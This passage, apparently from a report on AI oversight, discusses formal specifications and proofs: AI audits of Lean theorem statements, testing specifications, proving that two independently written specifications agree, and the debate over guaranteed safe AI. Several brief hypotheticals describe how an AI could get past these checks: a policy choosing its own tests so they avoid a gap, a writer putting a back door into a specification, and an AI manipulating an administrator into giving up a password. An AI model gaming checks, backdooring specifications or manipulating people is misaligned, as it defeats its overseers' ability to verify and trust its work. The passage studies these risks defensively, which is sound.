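People can read the specification themselves so that no AI has to be trusted with the verdict, but they can miss errors even under good conditions. Over ten months, Browning and colleagues wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and then reviewed each one in depth. The team included mathematicians with experience in Lean, but audits by two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still exposed mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements.

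In seven other cases, the published paper itself omitted an assumption that the theorem needs. One theorem, for example, bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is zero when ℓ is 1. Experts supply such assumptions without noticing, so the omissions are easy to overlook in review.

As with the AI reviewers in Philipp's system, nobody had to trust the auditors' reports of mistakes, because the team checked them before changing anything. The auditors reported no mistakes in the other 32 statements, but that is weaker evidence than a checked report. Checking false reports can also take a lot of time. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

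### Tests and counterexamples

Overseers can also test a specification on concrete cases, which takes less expertise than reading formulas. The table shows the results of testing four versions of the sorting specification on the input [3, 1, 3].

| The specification requires | Accepts [1, 3, 3] | Rejects the empty list | Rejects [1, 3] | Applies to this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | yes | no | no | yes |
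| Ascending order and the same numbers, ignoring repeats | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending order and each number as often as in the input | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but only for lists with fewer than zero members | yes | yes | yes | no |

The last version is worthless because no list has fewer than zero members, so every program meets it. Tests of outputs alone would miss this. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specification of this kind. It accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but it applied to none of the required inputs. They recommend scoring inputs and outputs separately. They built the example on purpose, so it does not show how often AI models make this mistake.

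A failed test is conclusive if people agree on the right answer for that case, but passing every test is not, because a policy can leave a gap in a case that nobody tried. If the policy also writes the tests, it can choose cases that avoid the gap. Automatic searches for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, like those of Ammanamanchi and colleagues, do not depend on the policy's choice of cases. But they find only statements that are false or empty, so they would miss the specification that admits the header.

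### Two specifications and a proof that they agree

A third method is to have two writers produce specifications separately and then prove that each specification implies the other. A proof checker can confirm both proofs, so nobody has to trust an AI's opinion that the two mean the same thing.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of translations. An expert had already confirmed one translation in each pair, so a successful proof extended the expert's judgement to the other without further human work. They found proofs for 113 pairs. They succeeded with all 46 pairs that had the same form after standardisation, but with only 67 of the 137 that had different forms. Nair and colleagues point out that a failed search for a proof does not show that two specifications differ in meaning.

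Two equivalent specifications can both be wrong. If both writers count the header as a login, by mistake or on purpose, the proof of equivalence will still succeed, so two copies of one model are again a poor choice. The method protects against collusion as long as at least one writer is honest and careful, because a specification with a back door is not equivalent to one without it.

When the two specifications differ, overseers can search for a request that one allows and the other forbids. In the server example, that would be a request from somebody who set the header without logging in. A person then only has to decide whether the server should grant this request, which is much easier than finding the difference by reading both formal specifications. If a person can write one of the specifications, it can be short and simple, and the AI can prove that a longer or more practical version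 is equivalent to it.

### How much of the world a specification can cover

All these methods assume that somebody could write a correct specification. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI, the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues set out, say this is realistic in computer security. There, the harmful event often happens inside a computer, such as a function granting a request that no rule permits. The model in the proof describes a processor or a programming language, which engineers designed to follow fixed rules.

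Defenders add that engineers have rarely used proofs mainly because they take so much work to produce, and that this work is shrinking quickly. Browning and colleagues' 50 theorems went onto a public leaderboard on 17 August 2026. By 2 October, people using AI provers had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of them, with varying amounts of human help. Defenders also expect ordinary testing to become less adequate as attackers gain more capable AI, so the limited use of proofs in the past is weak evidence of their future value.

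Critics reply that the harms people fear most from advanced AI happen outside computers. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to work from. Even with such rules, a proof about the real world would need accurate data about the world's starting state, which would be very hard to get. Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

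Biology is a good example because people fear that an AI could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. Proving that a molecule will harm nobody would require a model of how it acts in every human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

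Social harm is a further problem because people cannot agree how to define it, even when they know all the facts. Suppose an AI persuades an administrator to hand over a password. A specification could prevent this by forbidding the AI to send the administrator any messages, but a rule that permits honest advice and forbids manipulation would need a formal definition of manipulation.

Defenders can answer that a safety proof needs only a model that includes everything that could happen, even if it also includes much that could not, so the model does not have to predict the world. They can also choose a boundary that is easier to describe. For example, engineers could prove that a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences that an authorised laboratory has signed, instead of proving that no synthetic DNA will ever hurt anyone. The claim about signed sequences concerns software and cryptography,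 much like the specification for the server.

Critics answer that this proves a different and weaker claim. Somebody may steal the signing key, or the laboratory may approve a sequence without understanding what it does. A model meant to include everything that could happen is also of little use in biology if nobody knows what to include, and a model that allows for every possibility would rule out nearly everything people want to do.

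Making proofs easier to produce does not settle this disagreement, because it does not improve the definitions or models. Even in mathematics, finding proofs is no longer always the slow part. Browning and colleagues considered 207 papers and formalised the main results of 50. They report that theorems in several fields, including symplectic geometry, often cannot currently be stated in Lean because its library lacks the basic definitions. AI could help build those definitions, but they insist that each would still need careful review.

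The two sides are closer on software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified programs, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, and thinks a plan to build such programs instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. The defenders have the better case on the access-control function, since a short specification can state which requests it may grant. The critics have the better case on claims about what happens to people afterwards, because nobody has yet produced a model that could support a proof of them.

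Computer security also has the modelling problem, as the package registry in July showed. Kang and Kim note that if a system has a limited number of ways out, engineers can list them and check that each one is guarded. The proof then depends on whether the list includes every connection the deployed machines really have.
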